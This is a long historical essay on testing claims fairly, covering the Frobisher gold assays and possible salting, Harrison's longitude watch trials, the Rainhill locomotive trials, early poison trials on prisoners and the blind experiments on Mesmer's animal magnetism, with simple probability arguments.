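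*The Dartford Furnaces* describes how the Queen's commissioners built a large works at Dartford, in Kent, after some assayers blamed the earlier disappointments on small furnaces. The first trial there, in November 1578, "proved very evil". A trial in March 1579 came out at £15 a ton, and Schutz and his colleagues offered to buy the ore, but the sale fell through and the works soon closed. In *Benchmarks*, the geology writer David Williams (2016) puts the cost of the three voyages at £20,000 and the death toll at 24.

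In 1583 William Williams, the assay master who had rejected the first stone, tested the ore again. He found two specks of silver, much smaller than a pin's head, and fixed them to his report with sealing wax, as Sainsbury records. Auger omits the specks and reports that Williams found neither gold nor silver.

### What is in the rock

In 1985 the geologist Donald Hogarth helped rediscover Frobisher's biggest mine, on Baffin Island. For *Frobisher's 'Gold Mine'* (1999) he collected analyses of ten samples of its main ore, including pieces that had ended up in Dartford and Ireland. They averaged 3 parts of gold per billion, slightly less than the average for the earth's crust. The Canadian Museum of History describes a wider set of 66 samples from the mines, Ireland and Dartford. All but two of these, both from Dartford, contained extremely little gold.

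Writers disagree about how wrong the Elizabethans were, mostly because they compare the rock with different assays. Hogarth's "about 10,000 times too high" refers to Schutz's 1.2 ounces a ton in 1579, which is about 37 parts per million. Kranich's 14 ounces would be roughly 140,000 times too high, close to the "more than 100,000" in George's newspaper article *Martin Frobisher gold scam solved?* The £240 a ton of 1577 would be about 800,000 times too high, but nobody can check it, because none of the first stone is known to survive. That stone may have been a different kind of rock from the ore that Frobisher later mined. The first assayers called it marcasite, an iron sulphide, and Hogarth found hardly any sulphide in the later ore.

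Hogarth also considered whether the assayers had mistaken platinum metals, then unknown, for gold. There was far too little of those as well.

### Why the assayers found gold

All the silver from Schutz's half-ton trial of 1579 could have come from his additive, which was mostly lead ore. His surviving worksheet shows that he knew the additive contained silver and subtracted 10 ounces for it. But at the rate he wrote down himself, half an ounce for every quarter of a hundredweight, the 16 hundredweight he used held at least 32 ounces, and Hogarth puts the figure at 64. The whole trial yielded about 18 ounces.

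The gold is harder to explain. Hogarth suspected that it had also come from the lead, and Georges Beaudoin and Réginald Auger tested part of this idea. Frobisher's men had also made assays on Kodlunarn Island, their base in the Arctic, and archaeologists had found scraps of lead at the two workshops there. *Implications of the mineralogy and chemical composition of lead beads* (2004) reports that the scraps contained plenty of silver but almost no gold. Only one sample had a measurable amount of gold, 0.72 grams per tonne. Schutz would have needed about fifty times as much lead as ore to get even his 1.2 ounces a ton from lead like that.

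Beaudoin and Auger concluded that someone in London had probably salted the tests by deliberately adding gold. The lead makes an innocent explanation less likely, especially as some of it seems to have come from England. But it cannot prove salting, because it was found on the island, and the inflated results that launched the voyages came from London. The London assayers used other ingredients, including lead oxide from the Tower, where the Mint refined precious metals. The results of the island assays would help, but Frobisher said the records had blown out of his cabin window.

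The evidence against Kranich is stronger. Schutz accused him of using chemicals salted with gold, and according to the company paper, Kranich's own assistant, Robert Denham, exposed his "false works". Both men were interested parties, since Schutz was competing with Kranich to run the smelting works and Denham went on to work with Schutz. But Kranich's own figures also count against him. He reported 3 grains of gold from one pound of ore and almost exactly the same proportion from a hundredweight, which a stray speck of gold could not explain. If the gold came by accident from an additive, and he used as much additive as ore, the additive must have held about 14 ounces a ton. By his own account of what such ore was worth, that would have made it far more valuable than what most mines produce. He told Walsingham that the additive had been lying in his house for ten years, so he would have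 had to keep it all that time without noticing the gold.

In the same letter Kranich said Denham had spoiled the last quarter of the hundredweight, and that he himself had "made that quarter good" at the rate of the rest. He may have meant that he filled in a figure, or that he added metal. He offered to repeat the trial in front of two honest witnesses if Schutz and Frobisher stayed away.

Both assayers had good reasons to find gold. The company paper says that Schutz received a pension of £100 a year for life on condition that he made the ore worth £30 a ton. Kranich also got £100 a year, having asked for £200. The goldsmiths who found nothing could expect no such reward. The Canadian Museum of History points out that neither man would have gained in the long run from a fraud that the furnaces were bound to expose. It suggests that they believed in the gold and were prepared to inflate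 their results to win the contract. That fits Schutz quite well, since he later offered to buy the ore. The company paper also says that in February 1578 Frobisher found Schutz at his furnace, naked and sick from the fumes, and drew a dagger on him for being slow.

George suggests that Frobisher himself may really have believed his rocks were full of gold, because he understood so little metallurgy.

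### Asking until someone agrees

Honest error is enough to explain how the venture began. Suppose an assayer has a 10% chance of finding gold in a worthless rock, through dirty lead, bad weighing or wishful thinking. If six assayers test the rock independently, there is a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) that at least one reports gold. With twenty assayers, the chance is 88%. By the third week of March 1577, Lok had heard from, or heard of, six named men who had tested the stone. Agnello had found gold, but Williams, Wheeler, Needham, Dyer and Geoffrey had not.

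The weight of Agnello's positive result depends on whether one also counts the five negative ones. Suppose an assayer finds gold in 90% of rich rocks and, mistakenly, in 10% of worthless ones. Each positive result then multiplies the odds that the rock is rich by nine, and each negative result divides them by nine. Agnello's result alone would raise the odds ninefold, but all six results together would divide them by 6,561. The real assays were surely less independent than this calculation assumes, but together they clearly made gold less likely.

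The Mint also repeated its assays, and rightly, but it decided on three before it started and considered all the results. Lok kept going until he got a positive result, then stopped looking for new assayers. Financial History (2018) compares him to a hypochondriac in search of a doctor who will confirm his illness. Agnello's three positive results added little support, because the same man using the same materials is likely to repeat a mistake. Berkeley's workmen were hardly independent either, since their employer had guaranteed Agnello's contract.

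Lok listed the failed assays in his letter to the Queen, and Walsingham had arranged several of them himself. Baldwin, in *Speculative Ambitions and the Reputations of Frobisher's Metallurgists*, blames investors' excessive respect for the new discipline of assaying, but they respected it selectively. When an assay found no gold, they blamed the assayer or his furnace. Agnello's remark about flattering nature encouraged this, because if only a gifted assayer can find the gold, other assayers' failures don't prove that there is none.

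Lok could easily have tested that excuse. He had already given Agnello the stone without telling him what it was, and he could have done the same with ordinary black rock to see whether Agnello found gold in that too.

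## Trials with a pass mark set in advance

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way of finding a ship's longitude and wrote the required accuracy into the law. Parliament was more careful than Michael Lok, who had never decided beforehand how many assayers would have to find gold in his black stone before he believed in it. Fifty years after the law passed, the clockmaker John Harrison met Parliament's standard, then spent nine years trying to collect the second half of the money.

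### The Longitude Act

Longitude is a place's distance east or west of another. Sailors could find their latitude, the distance north or south, from the height of the sun or stars, but they could only estimate longitude from their speed and heading. In 1767 Harrison explained to general readers, in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*, how a clock could give longitude more accurately. The earth turns through 360 degrees in 24 hours, so noon comes four minutes later for every degree a ship sails west. A navigator can get the local time from the sun. If he also has a clock that still shows the time at his home port, the difference gives his longitude.

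The Act set three rewards, and Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 3* gives the original wording. The last two columns convert the accuracy required for each reward into clock time.

| Reward | Largest error allowed | Error in clock time | Daily error over six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 1 degree (60 geographical miles) | 4 minutes | 5.7 seconds |
| £15,000 | two thirds of a degree (40 miles) | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
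| £20,000 | half a degree (30 miles) | 2 minutes | 2.9 seconds |

Six weeks was about the length of a voyage to the West Indies, where the Act required the trial to take place. A clock could gain or lose much more than 2.9 seconds a day and still pass, as long as it did so steadily. If it always gained 20 seconds a day, the navigator could subtract 20 seconds for each day at sea. Clockmakers call this steady gain or loss the clock's rate, and only departures from it caused errors in the ship's calculated position.

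The Act also said that a method must be "Tried and found Practicable and Useful at Sea" (quoted in the Captain Cook Society's *Finding Longitude*). It gave no measure for this and left the judging to more than twenty Commissioners, later known as the Board of Longitude, who included politicians, naval officers and scholars.

### Harrison's first clocks

Harrison was a Lincolnshire carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking. In 1736 the navy carried his first sea clock to Lisbon and back. History Today's *Longitude* reports that it reached Lisbon with an error far too large to win a reward. It ran much better on the way home. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, Harrison correctly told the officers that the headland they took for the Start was the Lizard, which meant they were 60 miles off course.

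The Commissioners held their first recorded meeting in 1737 to discuss this clock, and granted Harrison £500 to build a better one. By 1760 his grants had reached £4,000, when the Astronomer Royal earned £100 a year, according to *The historian and the longitude* (Oxford University Press, 2017). Harrison abandoned his second clock before it went to sea and spent 19 years on a third, which still didn't keep time reliably. He then asked the Commissioners to test a fourth timekeeper, now called H4, which looked like a large pocket watch, though hardly anyone thought a watch could be accurate enough.

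### Jamaica

Harrison's son William took the watch to Jamaica in late 1761. On the way he predicted that the ship would sight Madeira earlier than the crew expected. The captain offered to bet five to one against him but held his course, and saw the island the next morning. Rupert Gould tells this story in *Longitude and Chronometers of the 18th Century* (1995). He puts the watch's error on reaching Jamaica, after allowing for its rate, at five seconds, equivalent to a little over one geographical mile.

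The Board recorded in its minutes, which Cambridge Digital Library has put online, that the experiments "have not been sufficient to determine the Longitude at sea". It ordered a second voyage. It also called the watch an invention of considerable public utility and awarded Harrison £2,500.

Harrison thought he had passed, but the five seconds depended on other people's measurements. Calculating the watch's error required the local time at both ends of the voyage and the true longitude of Jamaica. Two Commissioners, both astronomers, objected that someone at Portsmouth had moved the observing instrument between the morning and afternoon readings. Harrison replied that the objection showed they did not understand the instrument. The Board had three men calculate the result, refused to let Harrison appoint anyone to check them, and would not show him their work. When he saw it three years later,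 he said that two of the calculations proved nothing and the third was in his favour.

The secrecy was indefensible. Still, if two calculations out of three proved nothing, the Board had a good reason to repeat the trial.

### Barbados

For the second trial, the Board sent two astronomers, Nevil Maskelyne and Charles Green, ahead to Barbados to work out the island's longitude by observing Jupiter's moons. On the way they tested two rival methods, one of which used a "marine chair" designed by Christopher Irwin. The chair was supposed to hold an observer steady enough to watch Jupiter's moons from a ship. Maskelyne wrote to his brother that it "proves a mere bauble", and concluded that a telescope powerful enough for the job could never be used on a moving deck.

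The other method, lunar distances, relied on the moon's steady movement against the stars. A navigator measured the angle between the moon and a star, then used a table to find the time at home. The German astronomer Tobias Mayer had compiled tables good enough to try. Royal Museums Greenwich (2013) reports Maskelyne's later claim that his last lunar observation of the voyage was within half a degree of the truth. The method was now a serious competitor to the watch, and Maskelyne, one of its leading supporters, was measuring the watch's performance.

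William Harrison and the watch arrived in May 1764. After seven weeks its error was 38.4 seconds, or 9.6 geographical miles, less than a third of what the top reward allowed. The Harrisons complained about Maskelyne's role, although they had known of his appointment long before. Maskelyne and Green made the observations on different days, with four other people as witnesses.

The longitude the astronomers used to judge the watch was itself wrong. According to *Second Trial of John Harrison's H.4 to the West Indies*, Maskelyne's observations put Barbados almost nine miles from its true position, an error nearly as large as the one they found in the watch. Even if the two errors added together, the watch would have been within about 19 miles, and the limit was 30. The astronomers could therefore tell that it had passed, although their measurements were too rough to show exactly how accurate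 it was.

### One watch or a method

The Board accepted that the watch had kept time within the strictest limit, but it still had to consider the Act's other requirements. A method that only one elderly craftsman could supply was of little use to a navy, and the Commissioners did not know whether anyone else could make such a watch, how long it would take or what it would cost. They also wondered whether the watch had succeeded by chance.

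One way chance could have helped Harrison is that a mediocre watch happened to be right when somebody checked it. Suppose such a watch is equally likely to finish a voyage anywhere between ten minutes slow and ten minutes fast. It would come within the two-minute limit one time in five, and within 38.4 seconds about one time in sixteen. It would come within 38.4 seconds at Barbados and within five seconds at Jamaica only about once in 1,900 attempts. Two good voyages therefore make this kind of luck very unlikely, if the Jamaica figures can be trusted.

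Harrison might also have been lucky and made one exceptional watch that nobody could reproduce. More voyages with the same watch could not have ruled this out, so someone had to build another.

There were also practical doubts. In notes on the watch transcribed in Stanley's *The Principles of Mr. Harrison's Time-keeper* (2024), Maskelyne wrote that Harrison added a small pin to steady its beat only after it came back from Jamaica. He added that the watch was not equally well adjusted in every position, so on the way to Barbados it travelled in a movable box that kept it at the same angle when the ship changed tack. The trial had therefore tested the watch in the care of its maker's son, and an ordinary ship's officer might have done worse with it.

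Harrison's answer was mainly legal. The Act named a voyage and a limit, and he asked why Parliament had specified any trial if the Commissioners could add others whenever they liked. Harrison said that before the Barbados voyage William had asked the Board to put in writing that a success would earn the reward without further trials, and that Lord Sandwich, who was presiding, had told him this would be "mere tautology".

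Both readings of the Act were reasonable, because Parliament had set a numerical standard for accuracy but not for usefulness. Still, the Commissioners had encouraged Harrison for 27 years without telling him what would count as useful, and they should have told him before William sailed.

### The Act of 1765

The Board settled the matter by asking Parliament for a new law, which passed in May 1765. Harrison would receive the first £10,000, less the £2,500 he had already been paid, for explaining the watch and handing over all four timekeepers. He would get the other £10,000 once more timekeepers had been made and had proved accurate to within half a degree in a trial. Harrison said he would gladly have let a court decide what the old Act meant, but the new one made that impossible.

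He had to give the explanation under oath. Over about a week in August 1765 he took the watch apart at his house in London in front of three watchmakers, two clergymen with scientific interests, an instrument maker and Maskelyne. They certified that he had answered every question to their "entire Satisfaction". (Patent law later made explanations of this kind a general duty for inventors.)

A full explanation still might not have enabled anyone else to make the watch. Bennett (2014) points out in *James Short and John Harrison* that several of the astronomers who dealt with Harrison knew this problem from polishing telescope mirrors. Isaac Newton had written that people would learn polishing better by practice than from his description. James Short, the best telescope maker in London and a friend of Harrison's, was widely suspected of having a secret method, but no one ever found one, and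 he probably had only skill and patience. The pallets in Harrison's watch, which pass each push from the wheels to the balance, were tiny pieces of diamond, and according to Stanley it is apparently still unknown how Harrison shaped them.

Harrison also lost control of what he had disclosed. He said the panel had promised on their honour to keep it private, so that he could seek rewards abroad. Within a month one panel member had published an account in the newspapers, and in 1767 the Board published Harrison's drawings.

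### Ten months at Greenwich

Maskelyne, by now Astronomer Royal, received the watch at Greenwich in May 1766 and began a ten-month test. The watch gained nearly 20 seconds a day from the start, and he concluded that it could not reliably keep longitude within one degree for six weeks.

Harrison replied that Maskelyne had ignored the watch's rate. Harrison had changed the rate during an experiment after the disclosure, and the watch was gaining 18 or 19 seconds a day when he handed it over. The Board had not asked him for the figure. In six weeks from 6 July the watch gained 11 minutes 50 seconds, which would put a ship almost three degrees of longitude out if the navigator made no allowance for the rate.

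Harrison's own calculation was no fairer. He divided that gain by 42 days to get a rate of 16.9 seconds a day, then used it to correct the same six weeks, which guaranteed that the watch would end them with no error. He also offered the average rate over most of the trial, but a captain has to know the rate before he sails. By Harrison's account, Maskelyne judged each later period against the one before it, which is much closer to what a captain could do.

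The conditions of the test were poor too. Harrison said the watch had sat in a glass-topped box at a sunny window while the thermometer hung in the shade. Two locks, with keys held by different people, were meant to prevent tampering, but Harrison said a bent nail would open them. Maskelyne alone controlled the clock used to check the watch, and a change in that clock would have looked like an error in the watch. Harrison did not show that Maskelyne had changed anything, but the Board had given the test to a man with a known stake in lunar distances, and the result could convince only people who already trusted Maskelyne.

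### Kendall's copy

The Board took 18 months to tell Harrison how many more watches he must make and how it would test them. In April 1767 it proposed testing them for ten months with Maskelyne and two months aboard a ship anchored off Kent. Harrison, then in his seventies, pointed out that these tests could only prove that a man who had made one such watch could make another. He was right, because a second Harrison watch would not have shown that other people could make them.

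The Board got better evidence by paying Larcum Kendall, one of the watchmakers on the panel, to copy the watch. Harrison resented the terms, because Kendall got his money in advance and did not have to guarantee that the copy would work. Harrison also wanted to borrow the original so that other workmen could copy its parts, but the Board refused because it had promised the watch to Kendall.

Kendall finished his copy of Harrison's watch in 1770, and James Cook took it on his second voyage, from 1772 to 1775, through Antarctic cold and tropical heat. Cook was sceptical at first but came to call it "our trusty friend, the Watch". Its performance was strong evidence that Harrison's success had not been a fluke of workmanship, but it did not show that the navy could equip a fleet with such watches. Kendall had attended Harrison's disclosure and had the original to work from, and his copy still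 cost £450. Harrison had predicted that such watches would sell for about £100 within a few years.

Cook used the watch together with lunar observations. The two methods had competed at Barbados, but they worked best in combination. Schaffer (2014), in *Chronometers, charts, charisma*, describes how Cook steered by speed and heading for a few days at a time, checked his position with the watch every few weeks, and periodically reset the watch from lunar observations.

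Harrison had built a fifth timekeeper. George III had it tested at his own observatory at Kew, where it was wrong by only four and a half seconds after ten weeks. The Board would not count this test because it was unofficial. According to *Prior to Cook's second voyage*, the Board offered an official test in November 1771, in which the new watch would sail with Cook, but William declined because the trial would take too long. The Harrisons petitioned the House of Commons instead, and in 1773 Parliament paid Harrison £8,750.

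### Was Harrison persecuted?

Dava Sobel's bestseller *Longitude* (1995) made Harrison famous as a lone genius cheated by the scientific establishment. The 2025 Cambridge history of the Board gives a different picture of his early career. *The Early Commissioners in Transition* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes relations with him in the two decades after 1737 as cordial, and *Challenging Tropes* (Higgitt, 2017) calls his financial support unprecedented. The Commissioners had good reason to be careful with public money. AIP's *Book spotlight* (2025), an account of the Cambridge history, notes that failure and fraud were so common among projectors that the search for longitude had come to seem almost as cranky as perpetual motion.

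The same history helps explain why the 1760s went so badly. In the chapter *The Birth of the Board of Longitude*, Baker and colleagues argue that the Board only became a standing body then, largely because of the disputes over Harrison's watch and its two rivals. Before that, the Commissioners had met only occasionally, mostly to approve grants. They were therefore working out how to run a trial while they were judging one, and when Harrison objected they went to Parliament for stronger powers. Their inexperience accounts for much of the muddle, but it does not excuse hiding the Jamaica calculations or putting Maskelyne in charge at Greenwich. The popular story is partly right about these ten years, although it is wrong about the first 25.

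Later events supported the Board's doubts about usefulness. Harrison's watch never went into regular production. John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw developed cheaper, simpler timekeepers of quite different design, and ships began to carry these widely only in the early 1800s.

Even so, the Board gained very little by changing the terms. It could have paid Harrison in full after the disclosure, hired Kendall anyway, and learned just as much about whether other people could make the watch. Withholding £10,000 in 1765 saved the public at most £1,250, since Parliament paid the rest eight years later. In the meantime the Board lost the help of the person who knew most about the watch, who was offering to train other workmen and look for cheaper ways to build it.

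Parliament replaced the old rules for the longitude rewards in 1774. According to a bookseller's description on AbeBooks, the new Act halved the rewards and set out the trials in great detail. Watchmakers after Harrison knew what they would have to do, but none of them won the main rewards.

### The Rainhill trials

In 1829 the directors of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway had nearly finished their line but had not decided what would pull the trains. Two engineers they consulted, James Walker and John Rastrick, recommended fixed steam engines that would haul the carriages on ropes. George Stephenson, who was building the line, wanted locomotives. The directors could not settle the argument themselves, so in April they offered £500 for the best locomotive that met a published list of conditions. It had to pull three times its own weight at 10 miles an hour on level track. It also had to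 weigh no more than six tons, keep its boiler pressure to 50 pounds per square inch or less, and cost no more than £550.

Five machines came to Rainhill, near Liverpool, that October. The judges, who included Rastrick, fixed the details of the test only as the trials began. Each engine had to run back and forth over a mile and a half of track until it had covered about the distance from Liverpool to Manchester, then repeat this for the return journey. The change was late, but it applied to every entrant and brought the test closer to the work the railway needed done.

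*Cycloped*, powered by a horse walking on a treadmill, soon dropped out, and *Perseverance* was too slow. *Novelty* was fast and popular with the crowd but kept breaking down. Timothy Hackworth's *Sans Pareil* was over the weight limit for an engine on four wheels. The judges let it run anyway, and it broke down too. Only *Rocket*, built at the works of Stephenson's son Robert, completed the course. It averaged about 12 miles an hour with its load and reached nearly 30 on its last run.

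The directors gave *Rocket*'s builders the £500 and soon ordered more engines like it. They did not need a theory of steam power to do this, and engineers would not have an adequate one for about twenty more years. The directors learned from the trial that a locomotive could do a day's work on level track, but not how long *Rocket* would last, or whether the engines that broke down were badly designed or just hastily built. They bought *Sans Pareil* despite its failure, and it proved sound, pulling trains on the nearby Bolton and Leigh line for years.

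## Comparison groups and blind tests

The judges at Rainhill knew that the wagons would not have moved without a locomotive. It is harder to know whether a medicine caused a recovery, because many sick people recover without help. The usual way to find out what would have happened without the medicine is to leave some people untreated and compare them with those who took it.

### The poison trials

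In the summer of 1524, a surgeon named Gregorio Caravita offered Pope Clement VII an oil that he said would counteract any poison. Clement gave his physician two condemned criminals to try it on. Both men ate marzipan cakes laced with aconite, and Caravita anointed one with the oil (Taape 2022, *Alisha Rankin, The Poison Trials*). The untreated man died in agony. The other lived, and the pope commuted his death sentence to life as a galley slave.

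Antidotes seemed easier to test than other medicines. Physicians thought most drugs worked by adjusting the balance of four humours, which differed from patient to patient, so the effects were hard to observe. They believed a poison or an antidote acted through its whole substance, and either worked or did not. They also had an ancient model for the test in a text attributed to the Roman physician Galen, which recommended dividing animals into two groups and giving the antidote to only one before poisoning both (Tarrant, 2022, *A Poisonous Legacy*).

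A single survivor is weak evidence that an antidote works. If the dose of poison kills four people in five, a worthless oil would still pass a trial on one man 20% of the time. If, in addition, one antidote in 50 is genuine and genuine ones always work, one survivor raises the chance that the tested antidote is genuine from 2% to about 9%.

Clement's second prisoner also helped rule out the possibility that the dose was too weak to kill anyone. If *p* is the share of people the dose kills and the oil is worthless, the treated man will survive and the untreated man will die with probability *p*(1 − *p*). This is at most one in four, whatever the strength of the poison. Three pairs of prisoners with the same result would have lowered the maximum to one in 64. The calculation assumes that the two men were equally healthy and ate equal amounts. If Caravita chose which man to treat, he could have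 chosen the stronger one.

Tarrant reports Alisha Rankin's estimate that courts across Europe held about six human poison trials between 1560 and 1590. Some of the results became advertising. In 1583 Andreas Berthold, a healer without a medical degree, published a book praising a clay from Silesia. *Poison trials, panaceas and proof* (Rankin, 2018) describes the three letters he printed at the end, from two German princes and a town mayor. Physicians had tested the clay on dogs in two trials and on a condemned criminal in a third, and every subject given it survived. The letters were weaker evidence because readers did not know whether Berthold would also have printed any failures.

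The physicians who ran these trials looked down on market traders who poisoned animals, themselves or a stooge and then produced a cure. The trials were very similar to the traders' shows, but physicians working for a prince could at least supply the poison themselves, whereas a trader's stooge might have swallowed something harmless.

People at the time objected to the human trials on moral grounds. A ban on testing poisons on people, including condemned criminals, already existed by Galen's day, and the taboo lasted until the sixteenth century. Nobody told the two men in Clement's trial what was in the cakes. The official report explicitly stated that the pope had approved the use of their bodies and that the survivor still faced an adequate punishment.

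In 1581 the advisers of Count Wolfgang II of Hohenlohe, in the Holy Roman Empire, worried that a poison trial would look like an abuse of princely power and might even set off a revolt. They arranged for the prisoner to propose it as his own idea, and promised him that it would not spoil his chance of a good death. He was probably the criminal in Berthold's third letter. His consent meant little, since he already faced execution. The comparison in Clement's trial is even harder to defend, because the second man got the poison and no chance of a cure. The experimenters could have learned much of the same from tests on dogs.

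### Mesmer's proposal

Franz Anton Mesmer moved from Vienna to Paris in 1778 and soon had a large practice. He taught that an invisible fluid, which he called animal magnetism, ran through all living things, that every illness came from a disturbance in its flow, and that he could correct the flow by touch and gesture. His patients sat around an oak tub and pressed the iron rods sticking out of its lid against whatever part was ailing. Many went into convulsions, which he called crises and considered part of the cure. He wanted the government's approval, but would not reveal his methods without it.

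In September 1780 Mesmer proposed a trial to the Paris Faculty of Medicine through one of its members, Charles Deslon. Donaldson (2014) translates the full text in *Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism*. The Faculty and Mesmer would choose 24 patients with any disease except, apparently, venereal ones. Mesmer would treat twelve, and the Faculty would treat the rest by ordinary methods. They would assign patients to the two groups by lot, to prevent later arguments about age, temperament or symptoms. They would also fix the dates and form of the examinations beforehand. Government observers would attend each examination and sign the reports. None of them could belong to a medical body, so that the public would not suspect collusion.

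The Faculty rejected the proposal the same day. One member had already attacked Mesmer as a charlatan whose methods did not deserve examination. The Faculty told Deslon to be more careful and said it would strike him off at the end of the year unless he renounced his observations on animal magnetism.

Mesmer's plan was much better than the poison trials. Donaldson thinks it may be only the second known proposal to assign patients to treatments by chance. But twelve patients in each group was too few. If every patient had an even chance of recovering under either treatment, Mesmer's group would still have finished at least three recoveries ahead about 15% of the time, and at least five ahead about 3% of the time. The patients would also have known who was treating them. And because the Faculty's ordinary methods included bleeding and purging, Mesmer's group could have done better just because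 he avoided harmful treatments.

A win for Mesmer would therefore have been little evidence for his fluid. It would still have helped patients decide whom to go to, but the Faculty gave up the chance to get that information.

### Cures or the fluid?

In March 1784 Louis XVI appointed four doctors from the Faculty to investigate animal magnetism, and at their request he added five members of the Academy of Sciences, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, the astronomer Jean-Sylvain Bailly and Benjamin Franklin, then the American envoy in France. Mesmer refused to let anyone test whether the fluid existed. Deslon, who by then had his own practice, agreed to cooperate.

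Deslon wanted the commissioners to judge by cures. They refused because many people recover without treatment, and their report gives examples. A poor woman with a dangerous fever had refused all treatment except water and recovered completely. A surgeon had advised a girl with two swollen glands in her breast to take a remedy called Le Peintre's water, but she consulted two doctors and began other remedies instead. A fortnight later she had a violent coughing fit at the opera, after which the swelling disappeared. If she had taken the water, Le Peintre would have been credited with the cure. The commissioners also quoted Mesmer. When a member of the Academy had suggested using cures as evidence, Mesmer had replied that they prove nothing.

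Lavoisier thought that proving the fluid's existence from cures might take several lifetimes. He was too pessimistic about cures, since a large enough group of untreated patients, chosen by lot, would have shown how many people recovered without treatment. But he was right that cures could not show whether the fluid existed, because patients might also improve through hope.

The commissioners argued that magnetism could exist without being useful but could not be useful without existing. That is true of the fluid, but a treatment can help people even if the theory behind it is false. Deslon had made this point in 1780, writing that if Mesmer's only secret was to make the imagination work for health, it would still be a marvellous benefit. The commissioners did not test this possibility. They had decided not to compare patients, yet they concluded that public treatment could only harm patients'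 health in the long run.

### The experiments of 1784

The commissioners first tested magnetism on themselves. They sat around a private tub once a week, for up to two and a half hours, and felt nothing they could attribute to magnetism. They then watched Deslon and his assistants magnetise other people. Of the 14 sick people in these early tests, five seemed to feel something and nine did not. Three of the five were poor, and the commissioners made too much of this. They wrote that patients of a higher class had felt nothing, although two of the four society patients at the tub had reported effects. The report dismissed those effects as the result of attention and boredom.

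Lavoisier wrote in his notes that the only way to separate the effects of a physical agent from those of the imagination was to magnetise people without their knowledge, and to persuade others that they were being magnetised when they were not. His plan gave each commissioner a role. One would imitate Deslon's movements, another would write everything down, and only one would speak, slanting his questions to strengthen the subject's belief.

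An article in the James Lind Library makes a good case that Lavoisier designed the commission's experiments on mesmerism, which it calls the first known blind comparisons of two treatments. Popular accounts often credit Franklin, and Laukaityte (2018), in *Mesmerising Science*, calls the group the Franklin commission. But the article quotes a letter in which Bailly offers to come to Franklin's house and tell him about the planned experiments, so Franklin evidently had not designed them.

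In some of the blindfold tests, the magnetising was done by a doctor named Jumelin, who used his own method and ignored the magnetic poles that Mesmer and Deslon considered essential. He tried it on eleven people, and only one, a woman who worked as a porter, felt anything. While she could see his hand, she felt heat wherever he pointed. When the commissioners covered her eyes, she felt it in the wrong places. She also felt the same heat when he was doing nothing but she believed he had started.

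The commissioners then tried to produce full convulsions. Mesmer's followers held that a magnetised tree would affect any sensitive person beneath it. Deslon brought a boy of about twelve, chosen for his sensitivity, to Franklin's house at Passy. He magnetised an apricot tree in the garden while the boy waited indoors with a guard. The commissioners blindfolded the boy and had him hug four other trees for two minutes each. At the first, 27 feet from the apricot tree, he sweated and coughed. His headache and confusion grew at the next two, and at the fourth, 48 feet away, he lost consciousness and his limbs went stiff.

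Deslon said all trees were naturally magnetic and his presence had strengthened them. The commissioners replied that, if so, no sensitive person could safely walk into a garden. Their answer was fair, but the boy collapsed before he reached the apricot tree, so the commissioners never saw how he would have reacted to it.

Two of Deslon's most sensitive patients also came to Passy. The commissioners blindfolded one, whom the report calls P., and pretended that Deslon was in the room. She had a crisis after three minutes. Later, at Lavoisier's house, they offered her several porcelain cups that nobody had magnetised. She began to react at the second and went into convulsions at the fourth. Deslon then gave her water in a cup that he had magnetised. She drank it calmly and said she felt much better. While a doctor examined her eyes, someone held the magnetised cup behind her head for twelve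 minutes, and she did not react.

The other woman, a linen worker called B., took part in the best of the experiments. At Passy the commissioners sat her in front of a closed door and told her that Deslon was magnetising her from the other side. Within three minutes she was convulsing and had bitten her hand, leaving tooth marks. Later they invited her to a house on the pretext of sewing and seated her against a doorway covered with paper, which Deslon himself said the fluid could pass through. A doctor on the commission magnetised her from behind the paper, a foot and a half away, while she chatted cheerfully for half an hour. The doctor then magnetised her openly, deliberately using the poles in a way that should have had no effect. She felt ill after three minutes and had a full crisis within twelve.

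| B.'s situation | She believed she was being magnetised | She did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Someone was magnetising her | Crisis within 12 minutes | Nothing in 30 minutes |
| Nobody was magnetising her | Crisis within 3 minutes | Ordinary life |

The woman's reactions depended on what she believed, not on what anyone did to her. Using the same woman throughout answered the objection that she might have been insensitive to magnetism. She reacted when tested openly straight after the paper screen trial, which showed that she had not just been insensitive that day.

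The weakness was that the commissioners did many tests of false belief but very few in which they magnetised a sensitive person without her knowledge. Those few were enough evidence against Deslon's claim that the fluid threw such people into convulsions, but they could not have ruled out a faint, occasional effect. Animals could have supplied more cases, since nobody would have had to deceive them, but Bailly said that one could not ask an animal what it felt. This was a poor reason, because observers could have seen whether an animal convulsed.

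In June Deslon told the commissioners that imagination probably played the largest part in his treatment, and he invited them to study its uses with him. Their August report concluded that the fluid did not exist. As the commissioners had predicted, Mesmer replied that they had examined Deslon's practice, not his own.

The botanist Antoine-Laurent de Jussieu sat on a second commission, appointed from the Royal Society of Medicine. It also rejected the fluid, but he refused to sign its report and published his own. He agreed that imagination explained most of what he had seen, but a few patients had responded to gestures that they apparently could not see. He suspected that some kind of animal heat was passing between bodies, and thought that doctors should keep studying the treatment. His cases deserved a proper test, since without one nobody could say how often a patient might twitch at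 the right moment by chance or because she heard a sleeve rustle.

In 1800 the English physician John Haygarth published a trial that used the French method. Patients were paying for treatment with metal rods, called tractors, that supposedly drew out pain. Haygarth treated rheumatism patients with wooden imitations and got similar results. He advised anyone repeating the experiment to do it solemnly and to tell the patient about the wonderful cures first.

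### The arithmetic of guessing

Jussieu could have tested his exceptions simply by standing behind a screen and tossing a coin each minute to decide whether to point at the patient. Someone who did not know the result of the toss would have recorded whether she responded. If she felt nothing, her responses would have matched the coin only by chance.

If each of *k* independent rounds has *m* equally likely answers, a guesser gets them all right with probability (1/*m*)^*k*. With two answers per round, this is 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds and 1 in 1,048,576 for 20. In the base-rate calculation from the poison trials, a worthless oil passed one time in five. In a blind test, the judge can make the chance that a worthless invention passes as small as he likes by adding rounds, without learning anything about how the invention is supposed to work. Computer scientists use the same idea in protocols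 where the checker keeps a random choice hidden.

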